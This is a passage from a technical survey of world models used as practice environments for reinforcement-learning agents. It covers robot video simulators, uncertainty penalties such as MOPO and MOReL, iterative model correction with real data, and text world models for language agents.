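The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, distracting soft toys or a coloured cloth to the scenes, then built matching scenes for the physical robot. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractors would reduce performance least, a new background more, and a new object to handle most. Comparing conditions for this one policy gave an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. When the team compared five policies within each condition, the correlations were strong for backgrounds and distractors, but every policy did so badly with new objects that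 they were hard to tell apart.

Some tests would be too dangerous to run on hardware first. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with props. But the simulator was poor at modelling contact and small objects, and an object sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something else.

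*GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied what makes a world model reliable for evaluating policies, using seven world models, eight tasks and more than 324,000 rollouts. Reliability depended on the mix of training data, how the model represents actions, how much it remembers and the measure used to score it, so a ranking result for one video model may not hold for another.

### A passed test expires when the policy changes

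The Gemini policies in the Veo test had not trained in the simulator. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that agreement on rankings depends on the policies tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits an artefact. The noisy versions of OpenVLA show how far a world model's estimates can shift when actions become unfamiliar, and each training update changes the policy's actions.

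A test also covers only a short list of policies, while training searches a continuous range. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, it is nearly unavoidable that the model will rank some pairs of policies in that range in the wrong order. A test on eight policies can't establish a safe horizon either, because that requires a limit on the model's error for every state and action.

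The most direct test is to train a policy in the world model and measure how well it performs outside it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) standardizes this test. It fits the world model and reward model to recorded attempts, freezes both, trains a policy with GRPO, and scores the policy in the simulator that produced the recordings. *World-Gymnast* does the scoring on two physical robot arms, with a separate policy resetting the scene between trials. This kind of test checks the world model on the policies that training actually finds. But it requires a complete training run, and if the policy fails, the cause may be the world model, the reward model or the training algorithm.

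### Short rollouts from real states

When researchers can't be sure where a world model is wrong, they can limit how much the agent relies on it. MBPO (model-based policy optimisation) keeps imagined rollouts very short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each rollout from a state in the log and let the current policy act in the world model for k steps. Because the starting states come from all stages of the task, the agent can practise the end of a 1,000-step task without imagining the 990 steps before it.

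Their analysis gives a limit on how much worse the policy can do in reality than in these branched rollouts. Let ε_π be the largest difference between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the world model's error under the current policy. Both are total-variation distances. If no reward exceeds r_max, the real return J and the return J_k from branched rollouts satisfy

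J ≥ J_k − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m/(1−γ)]

The first two terms arise because the starting states come from an older policy, and they shrink as the rollouts get longer. The last term is the accumulated error of the world model, which grows with every step. The first two terms add up to γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)², so going from k to k + 1 steps improves the guarantee only if

γ^k ε_π > ε_m

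With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy change of ε_π = 0.10 and a model error of ε_m = 0.09, the best rollout length is 11 steps. If the model error is as large as the policy change, the best length is zero, so the agent shouldn't use the model.

An earlier version of the bound always gives zero as the best rollout length. It takes the model's error on the old policy's data and adds 2ε_π for the worst case as the policy changes, so each extra step loosens the bound more than it tightens it. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the error grew. It rose as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data. Using the measured error in the bound makes short rollouts reasonable, but because that error is an estimate, the bound no longer guarantees anything by itself.

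In the experiments, the world model was an ensemble of seven networks, and each imagined step used one of them at random. On some tasks, every rollout was one step long. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, rollouts grew from 1 to 15 steps during training, and on two other tasks they grew to 25.

MBPO matched the final performance of the best methods without a world model and learned much faster. It trains its policy with an algorithm called SAC. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. Updating SAC's policy as often as MBPO's, but without imagined data, helped only slightly. On Hopper, single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too long for effective learning.

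The policies also didn't appear to exploit the model. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the simulator were highly correlated, and across tasks the model tended to underestimate the return. However, MBPO kept collecting real data, so these results apply to the full loop, not to a frozen model. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested MBPO on fixed datasets, where it often beat methods without a world model, but its results were erratic.

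If the reward arrives only when the mug is on the shelf, most 10-step rollouts contain no reward, so the policy has to rely on the critic's estimate of what comes later, which can also be wrong. Short rollouts also limit where the agent can practice. Because they start from recorded states, the agent can reach an entirely new part of the kitchen only if it lies within k steps of one of those states.

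### Penalising uncertain predictions

Another approach is to let the agent go anywhere in the world model but charge it for entering places where the model may be wrong. In MOPO, Yu and colleagues replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this type usually take u from the disagreement within an ensemble. Plan2Explore uses the same signal as a bonus, to send an agent to places the model doesn't know. Here it is a penalty, because with a frozen model no new data will arrive to correct the error. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues instead used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted.

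If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return in the world model can't exceed its real return. An agent that maximises the penalised return is then raising a floor under its real performance. The policy π̂ that it finds satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π) for every policy π

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's imagined rollouts. The agent is therefore sure to do about as well as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. A much better policy that passes through uncertain states has a large U(π), and the guarantee for it is correspondingly weak.

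The theory can require a very large penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a total-variation error u, λ is γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. A 1% error would then subtract 0.99 from the reward at each step, when that reward is at most 1. In practice, researchers choose a smaller λ by trial and error and can only estimate u, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a sharp line instead. They train several networks f₁, f₂, … and measure the largest disagreement between any two:

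disc(s, a) = max_{i,j} ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown. An agent that takes an unknown action goes to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty on every step. This makes the world model pessimistic about unknown pairs. Without this safeguard, performance on three of four simulated robots could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With it, learning was stable, and returns in the pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real ones.

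The table shows results on fixed datasets from three simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Mixed" data were collected throughout an agent's training up to a certain level, "medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-expert" data come from both a fully trained policy and a weaker one. BRAC-v uses no world model and penalises the policy for moving away from the one that collected the data.

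| Dataset | Imitation | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 | 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Walker, medium | 6.6 | 12.7 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 | 0.8 |

The penalty usually improved on plain MBPO, sometimes by a lot. But on the last dataset, MOPO scored less than half as much as MBPO, and copying the recorded actions beat both. Yu and colleagues suggest that it is harder to learn a model that generalises when the actions in the data vary little, which may explain MOPO's weak results on the medium datasets.

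Pessimism also rules out good behaviour. MOReL counts an action as unknown when nobody can vouch for the prediction, even if the prediction happens to be right. If the robot has never reached for the mug from the right, the networks will probably disagree about what follows, and the agent will learn to avoid that side even if it offers a quicker and safer grasp. Kidambi and colleagues' guarantee contains a term for this loss:

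2R_max/(1−γ) · E[γ^T]

Here R_max is the largest reward magnitude, and T is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. At γ = 0.99, γ^T is about 0.90 for T = 10 and less than 0.01 for T = 500. A gap in the data near the start of a task can therefore leave almost no guarantee that the learned policy will come close to the best one. MOReL's return on Ant fell from 3,663 to 1,001 when the data came from an untrained policy instead of a partly trained one.

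MOPO's softer penalty lets an agent cross a few uncertain states if the reward beyond them is large enough. In one test, Yu and colleagues used recordings of the half-cheetah learning to run, but changed the reward so that it also had to jump. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded attempt.

Subtracting a penalty can also worsen an existing bias. *Puzzle it Out* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, points out that if the model already underestimates the reward, the penalty can further degrade the policy. It instead leaves the reward unchanged and samples uncertain rollouts less often during training. This bias matters for video models because both WorldGym and the Veo simulator underrated familiar policies.

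### Staying close to a reference policy

The simplest safeguard doesn't require any estimate of the world model's error. The algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data or a copy trained to imitate it:

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

As in Dreamer 4's objective, the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets how close the policy must stay to it.

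The drawback is that the penalty does not depend on where the model is accurate. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) notes that with an almost perfect model, an ideal algorithm would search among all policies, but a method tied to a reference policy would still search only near that policy. In the jumping test, BRAC-v reached a return of only 871, less than half that of the best recorded attempt. Its high score on the medium Walker data shows that staying close can be a good strategy when the data cover a narrow range of reasonable behaviour. Similar actions can also lead to different outcomes, since a slightly weaker grip may be enough to drop the mug.

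Clipping, as in PPO and GRPO, is a looser restriction. *World-Env* (2025) trains a VLA policy in a world simulator and clips each update relative to the policy at the start of the current iteration. Because this reference policy changes every iteration, many small updates can still move the agent far from its data.

### Do the safeguards work with large video models?

The original tests of MBPO, MOPO and MOReL used small networks that predict the positions and speeds of simulated joints. Researchers have since applied penalties to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a MOPO-style penalty with PPO in a learned model of a robot's dynamics. The paper uses disagreement within an ensemble as the penalty, on the grounds that it closely follows the trend of the prediction error.

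*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) re-examines that claim and separates three ways it could fail. First, the ensemble's disagreement may be much smaller than the error on a single step. A larger penalty could correct this if the ratio of disagreement to error were constant. Second, all the networks may make the same error, which disagreement can't reveal and a larger penalty can't correct. Third, disagreement about one step doesn't measure the error that has built up over a long rollout. This is less serious for training than it may seem, because the penalty only has to cover one step at a time.

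Ensembles also take a lot of memory and compute at this scale. Seven copies of Dreamer 4's world model would have 14 billion parameters, and every copy would have to generate each frame. Hansen and Wang avoided the extra copies by sampling one model several times, but they used the spread of the samples to find informative data, not to penalise a policy.

Short rollouts and reference policies are easier to apply in other systems. WoVR starts some rollouts near the decisive moments of a task, and Dreamer 4 combines short rollouts with a penalty for deviating from human behaviour. Both improved their policies, but neither result isolates the effect of the safeguard. WMPO improved its policies on LIBERO without a reference penalty, except on long tasks.

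Disagreement penalties are especially unreliable for video models that have learned mainly from successful attempts, because these models tend to show success even after actions that should fail. If several copies of a model learn from the same one-sided recordings, they may all show a mug rising after a grasp that is too weak. Their disagreement would be small, so the agent would receive almost no penalty for the weak grasp.

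## Returning to the real environment to correct the world model

Penalties and short rollouts keep an agent away from situations where the world model may be wrong, but they don't correct the model's errors. If the robot has never reached for the mug from the right, we can instead let it try that grasp in the kitchen and add the result to the world model's training data. This takes robot time, and often a person to put the mug back.

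### Why one batch of data can fail

Control engineers have long worked in rounds. They fit a model, design a controller with it, test it on the actual machine, and collect more data where the controller performed badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. "Agnostic" means they don't assume the learner can represent the true environment exactly.

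They began with the single pass, which they call Batch. The learner samples states and actions from an exploration distribution ν, such as the behaviour of an expert, fits a model to the results, and computes a policy π̂ in that model. Let J be a policy's expected total cost in the real environment, so that lower is better. For any other policy π′,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · H · ε

Here ε_oc is how much π′ beats π̂ inside the model, so it is small if the learner optimised well. ε is the model's average error on data from ν, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. H is γC/(1−γ)², where C is the range of possible costs, so errors are again multiplied by the square of the horizon, as in the simulation lemma. Finally, c_π is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy π visits a pair to how often the exploration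 distribution ν does.

If one reach in 1,000 in the exploration data comes from the right, and the new policy reaches from the right half the time, the ratio c_π̂ is at least 500. If the data contain no such reaches, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell expect such cases in practice, because a model may badly underestimate the cost of a region it has little data on, leading the policy to go there. They also construct examples in which the bound holds with equality, so a tighter analysis can't remove the problem. Sampling all states and actions equally often would keep the ratio finite, but the ratio would grow with the number of states and actions, and nobody can place a robot in every possible state.

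### Collecting data under each new policy

The remedy adapts DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for imitation learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Collect new transitions, half of them from ν and half by running the current policy.
2. Add them to the dataset, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
3. Fit the model to the whole dataset.
4. Compute a new policy in the new model.

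After N rounds, the best of the policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c_π′ · H · (ε_mdl + ε_rgt)

where ε_oc is now an average over the rounds. The ratio c_π̂ has gone, because half of each round's data comes from the policy under test. The model's error along that policy's path can therefore be at most twice its average error on the round's data. If the policy starts reaching from the right half the time, about a quarter of the new reaches will come from the right, and the model can no longer get them wrong without a visible loss.

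The error now has two parts. The first, ε_mdl, is the average error of the best single model on the data from all rounds. The second, ε_rgt, is the average regret, which is how much worse the actual sequence of models did than that single model. A learning algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows, typically in proportion to 1/√N. Refitting to all the data so far, with some regularisation, achieves this for linear models and other cases with a convex loss. A model fitted only to the latest data might correct one error and bring back an older one.

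The algorithm is guaranteed to find a good policy unless no available model fits the combined data well, in which case the researchers need a more flexible model. A single pass doesn't have this guarantee, because a model can fit its training data closely and still produce a bad policy.

This result assumes that the cost function is known, whereas many robot systems use a learned judge. It also assumes that the learner can find a nearly optimal policy in each model. The result still depends on the ratio c_π′, so it guarantees little relative to a good policy that often visits states that are rare under ν. New data from the current policy may never reach the states where model errors make such a policy look bad. Neural network losses also aren't convex, so the usual no-regret results don't cover them.

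The bound is also uninformative unless the model is very accurate. With costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, H is 9,900, but no policy's total cost can exceed 100. So even with perfect coverage, the model's error must be below about 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out. The theorem is more useful as a reason to use the procedure than as a prediction of how well it will perform.

Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter whose state consists of 21 numbers. In one task, it had to hover while random forces pushed it. In some runs the controls also took effect one step late, which their linear models could not represent. They collected exploration data from three sources: noisy points around the desired flight path, an expert controller, and the expert controller with added noise. With 100 new transitions per round, the iterative method eventually produced good hovering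 with all three sources, while the batch method did so with only one of the three in each version of the task. The iterative method also beat the expert controller, because its model became accurate in the states that the learned policy visited.

An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng also collected data under each new policy, but it used the expert only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of new exploration data. As the expert's share of the dataset shrinks, training can trade accuracy on the expert's states for a better fit to the states around a mediocre policy. Ross and Bagnell therefore keep the dataset at half expert data and half data from the learned policies.

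### Two rounds on a physical arm

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop with a large video model and a physical robot arm. The five tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. They are difficult to reproduce in a hand-built simulator because they involve a lot of contact and soft or loose materials. The starting policy was π0.5, a VLA fine-tuned on 25 expert demonstrations per task. The world model, Ctrl-World, was already trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings.

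In each of two rounds, the arm made 50 attempts at each task, and a person recorded whether each one succeeded. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on all the attempts so far, mixed with the original DROID data to prevent overfitting. The DROID data therefore serves roughly the same purpose as Ross and Bagnell's exploration data. The policy then made 500 imagined attempts per task, a vision-language model picked out the successes, and the policy learned to imitate the successful attempts, both real and imagined. The two rounds produced 500 real attempts and 5,000 imagined ones.

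Fine-tuning on the real attempts largely corrected the optimistic bias that the world model had learned from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded clips in which the robot touched an object, 20 of which showed failures. The world model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes when fine-tuned only on expert data, but only one when also fine-tuned on the policy's attempts. The judge had a similar bias. When asked for a plain yes or no, it accepted 8 of 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample as successes, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8.

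The table shows the average success rate (%) over the five tasks. The comparison method has no world model. It gets the same number of real attempts and imitates the successful ones.

| Method | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 46.0 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| VLAW | 46.0 | 74.4 | 86.8 |

The paper's abstract says VLAW improves on the starting policy by 39.2 percentage points, although the rates in its appendix, shown here, differ by 40.8. In both, the imagined attempts add 11.6 points. With 250 trials per method, that gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

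After one round, VLAW did almost as well as the comparison method did after two, so the imagined attempts helped about as much as another 50 real attempts per task would have. They helped most with drawing a circle, where VLAW succeeded in 78% of trials and the comparison method in 56%. In one real attempt, the robot failed to close the circle. Starting from the same first frame, the world model could generate many different attempts, and the successful ones gave the policy examples to imitate in a situation where it had only failed.

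### One update in the middle of training

Jiang and colleagues designed WoVR to work with a fixed number of attempts in the real environment. They used the LIBERO simulator as that environment and allowed 2,500 attempts for each of four groups of ten tasks. For each group, the starting policy made 1,500 attempts, which the researchers used to train a world model. The policy then practised in that model with GRPO. The improved policy made the other 1,000 attempts, and the researchers fine-tuned the world model once on these before the policy continued practising in it.

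The next table compares average success rates, in percent, for methods that used the same number of real attempts. One column is for starting policies trained on one demonstration per task, and the other is for those trained on the full set of demonstrations.

| Method | Single demonstration | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5 | 88.1 |
| GRPO directly in LIBERO | 44.6 | 89.7 |
| WMPO, frozen world model | 50.9 | 92.4 |
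| WoVR | 69.5 | 96.0 |

Direct training did worst because 2,500 attempts are few for GRPO, which learns from fresh attempts by the current policy and cannot keep reusing old ones. A world model can turn the same recordings into many more imagined attempts. The result doesn't mean that imagined practice would beat unlimited practice in LIBERO.

The learning curves show why an update was needed. During the first stage, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in LIBERO lagged behind, so the world model was overestimating the policy's progress. The gap narrowed after the update.

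WoVR also starts some rollouts shortly before a task tends to go wrong. For each task, Jiang and colleagues chose a fixed time step at which the initial policy typically struggled. The world model receives the first frame of a recorded attempt, which anchors the overall scene, and the four frames leading up to the chosen step. Without these starts, the average over two of the task groups fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

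The method also worked on two physical robot arms, each tested on three tasks with 30 trials per task. It raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm, where WMPO reached 64.5%, and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise AgileX arm, where WMPO reached 18.9%.

### Running the exploits on a humanoid

In both of those systems, the policy's attempts revealed the world model's errors as a by-product. Amigo and colleagues looked for errors deliberately by training policies in the world model of their humanoid until some found ways to collect undeserved reward, then running those policies on the physical robot.

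The task was to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. In the world model, the agent learned one movement that made the imagined box jump into the robot's hand and another that pulled the box in from a distance. When the real robot tried these movements, the box didn't follow. Each recording therefore paired the exploiting actions with their real consequences, which the training data had lacked.

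A policy whose movements make sense only in a faulty simulation can be risky to run on a real robot. In this case, the policy could shift each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians (about one degree) per step.

The first version of the world model learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play. Seven rounds of running exploits then added 4.4 hours of data, between 0.19 and 1.00 hours per round, for a total of 20.9 hours. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned this first version again on the play data plus all the corrective data so far. They also gave it a new reward head, the part that scores each frame. Restarting from the first version each time, instead of fine-tuning the previous round's model, may have limited side effects from earlier repairs.

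A human operator also searched for errors by steering the imagined humanoid with a headset and motion sensors. The team then recorded more data where it behaved wrongly. A person will notice strange behaviour whether or not it earns reward, but can only try what comes to mind. The training algorithm tries far more, and the errors it finds are by definition ones that mislead training.

Both exploits disappear in the published before-and-after rollouts. The final policy lifted the physical box in eight of ten attempts, but Amigo and colleagues did not compare it with a policy trained in the unrepaired model or in a model given 4.4 more hours of ordinary play. The value of targeting the exploits is therefore plausible but unmeasured. Removing every misranked pair of policies is nearly impossible for an imperfect model, but repairs of this kind only have to remove the pairs that training finds.

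### How often to update the world model

The schedules in these studies differ enormously.

| System | Real environment | New data and updates |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Atari games | Continuous, with one update per 128 steps in a typical setting |
| Ross and Bagnell | Simulated helicopter, hovering | 50 or 100 rounds of 100 transitions |
| Amigo and colleagues | Physical humanoid | 7 rounds of 0.19 to 1.00 hours |
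| Guo and colleagues | Physical arm | 2 rounds of 50 attempts per task |
| Jiang and colleagues | LIBERO | 1 update with 1,000 attempts per task group |

Frequent updates to the world model give the policy less time to build on an error before new data correct it. They suit a game, which is always available and resets itself. With a physical robot, somebody would have to stand by throughout training to reset the objects. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason to update rarely, and add that policy training is more stable when the world model seldom changes.

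Large video models are also slow to update. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed about three days on eight high-end GPUs to fine-tune one for their robot tasks. DreamerV3's world model is much smaller, so it can be trained a little at every update. A video model on that schedule would spend most of its time waiting for data or delaying the policy.

When the world model is updated rarely, the timing of each update matters more. A natural signal that an update is due would be a gap between imagined and real success, like the one that grew during WoVR's first stage. Researchers could check for it with a few real attempts, but only a large gap would stand out, because with 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. None of the robot studies compared different numbers of updates, such as two and ten, on the same amount of real data,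 so the best schedule is still a matter of judgement.

### Correcting the model with human judgements

If more robot time is unavailable or unsafe, people can correct some of the world model's errors by judging what it generates. In RENEW (Bhamidipaty et al.), people choose the more realistic of two imagined transitions, and the world model is trained on their choices.

For a sequence σ of states and actions, let ℓ(σ) be the sum of log p_θ(s′ | s, a) over its steps, the log probability that the world model gives to what happens in it. The predicted probability that a person will find σ₀ more realistic than σ₁ is

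P(σ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)))

In the experiments, every sequence was a single transition, so the formula reduces to p₀/(p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the world model assigns to the two transitions. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to an agent walking through a wall and 0.3 to the wall stopping the agent. It then predicts that a person would choose the second outcome only one time in three. When the person does choose it, training raises that outcome's probability relative to the other's.

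This is the formula that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses to train a reward model, with the world model's log probability in place of the reward. RENEW's questions are about transitions on which an ensemble of three networks disagrees, and it remeasures the disagreement after each round of training.

Choosing the comparisons well also protects what the model has already learned. RENEW doesn't train on the original data, which may be private or too large to keep, so the model can forget what it learned from that data. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random starting points raised the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while the same number of targeted comparisons lowered it to 0.026. With 1,600 comparisons, the advantage of targeting fell from 6.8 percentage points in 5-by-5 mazes to 1.7 in 20-by-20 mazes.

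Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty but did not test whether agents trained in the repaired models stopped exploiting them. The method is also meant for obvious errors, such as an object passing through a wall. A person can reject a video in which a mug floats to the shelf, but finding out whether a particular gripper can hold a particular wet handle requires a test in the real kitchen.

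### How much of the gain comes from the loop?

A policy can improve a great deal in a world model that never changes. For example, Yang and colleagues describe RISE as self-improving, but only its policy improves, through repeated rounds of imagined practice. They train the world model beforehand on recorded data and then keep it fixed.

They call the world model compositional because it consists of two separate networks. A dynamics model generates the next frames for several cameras, and a value model scores how far the task has progressed. The value model learns partly from the time elapsed in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to the goal. That signal alone tends to miss small mistakes, so the value model also learns by temporal differences, much as Dyna-Q does, from real attempts that end with +1 for success or −1 for failure. The advantage of a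 sequence of H movements is

A = (1/H) Σ_k V(ô_{t+k}) − V(o_t)

which is the average value of the imagined frames minus the value of the starting frame. Since the score doesn't depend on how the attempt ends, the dynamics model never has to imagine a whole task. Each rollout covers at most two sequences of movements. The policy receives the advantage as an input and learns which actions go with high and low values. On the robot, it is asked for actions with the highest advantage.

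The table gives percentage success rates on a physical two-armed robot. RECAP is a method that learns from the same recorded data without imagined practice.

| Task | π0.5 | RECAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bricks from a moving belt | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| Packing a backpack | 30 | 40 | 85 |
| Closing a box | 35 | 60 | 95 |

RISE outperformed RECAP by 35 to 45 percentage points without any new real attempts during the imagined practice. But the data recorded before that practice already included a policy's own successes and failures in the real environment, so the world model had been trained on some of the mistakes that such policies make.

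Real data also helped the policy directly, apart from correcting the world model. Yang and colleagues mixed recorded actions into the policy's training data and varied their share in the brick-sorting task. With 10% real data, the policy completed the task 5% of the time. Its success rate rose to 50% with 60% real data, then fell to 30% with 90%. They attribute the low rate at 10% to the policy forgetting what it had learned from real experience, and the drop at 90% to the policy staying too close to the recordings.

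Imitating real successes, without a world model, was enough for 29.2 points of VLAW's 40.8-point gain. The remaining 11.6 points measure the benefit of imagined attempts, not the benefit of updating the world model a second time. Guo and colleagues did not test a version that kept the first round's world model throughout the second round, which would have isolated the effect of that update.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to separating the loop from the extra data. They trained four versions of WoVR on two of LIBERO's task groups, starting from a policy with an average success rate of 50.0%. Three of the versions differ only in the real attempts behind the world model:

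| Real attempts used to train the world model | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8 |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5 |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, then 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5 |

Another 1,000 real attempts by the old policy added 1.7 percentage points. When the improved policy made those attempts instead, the result was 5.0 points higher still. This supports Ross and Bagnell's argument that it matters which policy collects the data. But 25.8 of the 32.5 points gained came from the first pass, before the world model had any data from the improved policy.

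On these two task groups, with 2,500 attempts by the starting policy and no update to the world model, WMPO averaged 66.6% and WoVR reached 77.5%. WoVR's better video model and its starts near the decisive moments therefore probably account for about 11 of the 16 points between the two finished systems, and updating the world model for the other five.

The table gives no margins of error, so a five-point difference is only suggestive. The comparison also leaves out LIBERO's group of long tasks, where the world model has the most time to make errors.

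## Language models as practice environments for language agents

When an agent is a language model, its environment often consists of text. The agent reads a web page, a program's output or a description of a room, and acts by writing a command, such as one to click a button. A second language model can then stand in for the environment by predicting text, whereas a robot's world model has to predict images or joint positions. The second model receives the history and the agent's latest action, and generates the next observation, often with a reward of 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent completed the task. Researchers call a language model in this role a text world model.

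Because of its pretraining, such a model can generate a believable page for a shop it has no data on, but the page may be false. In an invented example, an agent has to buy a red kettle for less than $40. It searches for "red kettle", and the world model generates a list that includes a kettle for $34.99. The agent opens the product and clicks "Red", and the next page reads "Colour: red. In stock." The agent clicks "Buy now" and receives a reward of 1. In the actual shop, this kettle comes only in black or white, so there is no "Red" button.

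The generated page looks plausible because many shops sell red kettles at that price, but the agent has earned a reward for an action that is impossible in the real shop. A robot might similarly be rewarded for a grasp that missed the mug.

### Five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of text world models in five environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (ScienceWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They recorded 40,000 attempts by GPT-4o in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in the shop, keeping failures as well as successes. For the tools, they used a public dataset of 160,000 single exchanges. They then fine-tuned two small language models to predict the next observation.

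The table shows the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real observation and reward. The middle column gives the best result among seven large general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given three examples in the prompt.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 |
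| WebShop | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The two columns show different models, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. It does show that a small model trained on the right data can beat much larger models that weren't. Some scores are near-perfect partly because the world model in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Exact matching is too strict for TextWorld, where several wordings can describe the same state.

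### The consistency ratio

Even 98.6% accuracy leaves room for trouble. If errors were independent, a 30-step rollout at that accuracy would be free of them only about 65% of the time. Many errors don't matter to the task, though, so Li and colleagues also tested whole rollouts. They let an agent act inside the world model, recorded its actions and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

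CR = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent acting in the real environment

For example, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of the WebShop tasks when it acted directly in WebShop. The actions it chose inside the fine-tuned Qwen model completed 16.5% when replayed in WebShop, so the ratio was 0.56. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent happens to choose better actions in the world model. Across seven agents, it was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop.

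The ratio doesn't show how many successes in the world model carried over to the real environment. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini won every game inside the world model, but the same actions won only 69% of the real games. In WebShop, the agents' average success rate was 21.8% in the world model and 20.1% on replay, compared with 30.2% when they acted in the real shop. The main problem there seems to have been that the world model led agents away from purchases they would otherwise have got right. Because the ratio compares totals, errors on different tasks can also cancel out. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) adds a pairwise version that compares individual trajectories.

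A shop is harder to simulate than a household because no general rule determines which products a search will bring up, so the world model would have to know the shop's catalogue. In ALFWorld, a household environment, the world model can work out what the agent will see when it opens a drawer from the description of the starting state. When Li and colleagues started the shop rollouts with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. More training data also helps. World models stopped improving at around 20,000 trajectories in the household, science and adventure environments, but they kept improving up to about 70,000 for the shop and were still improving at 160,000 for the tools.

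The range of behaviour in the training data matters here, as it does for robots. The world models, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, often worked badly for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent that made different mistakes. In a smaller experiment in ScienceWorld, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 in a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o trajectories and 0.81 in one trained on 1,000 trajectories from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. The average ratio for those four agents hardly changed.

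Li and colleagues tested text world models both as a source of training data and as a way for an existing agent to look ahead before it acts. Training a small agent to imitate 1,000 successful trajectories worked about as well with trajectories from the world model as with real ones. In WebShop, where checkout ends the task and can't be undone, agents simulated the checkout first and bought only if the world model predicted success. Allowing up to two such checks raised success rates by 1 to 16 percentage points without training the agents. More checks didn't always help, because repeated checking changed the agents' later behaviour.

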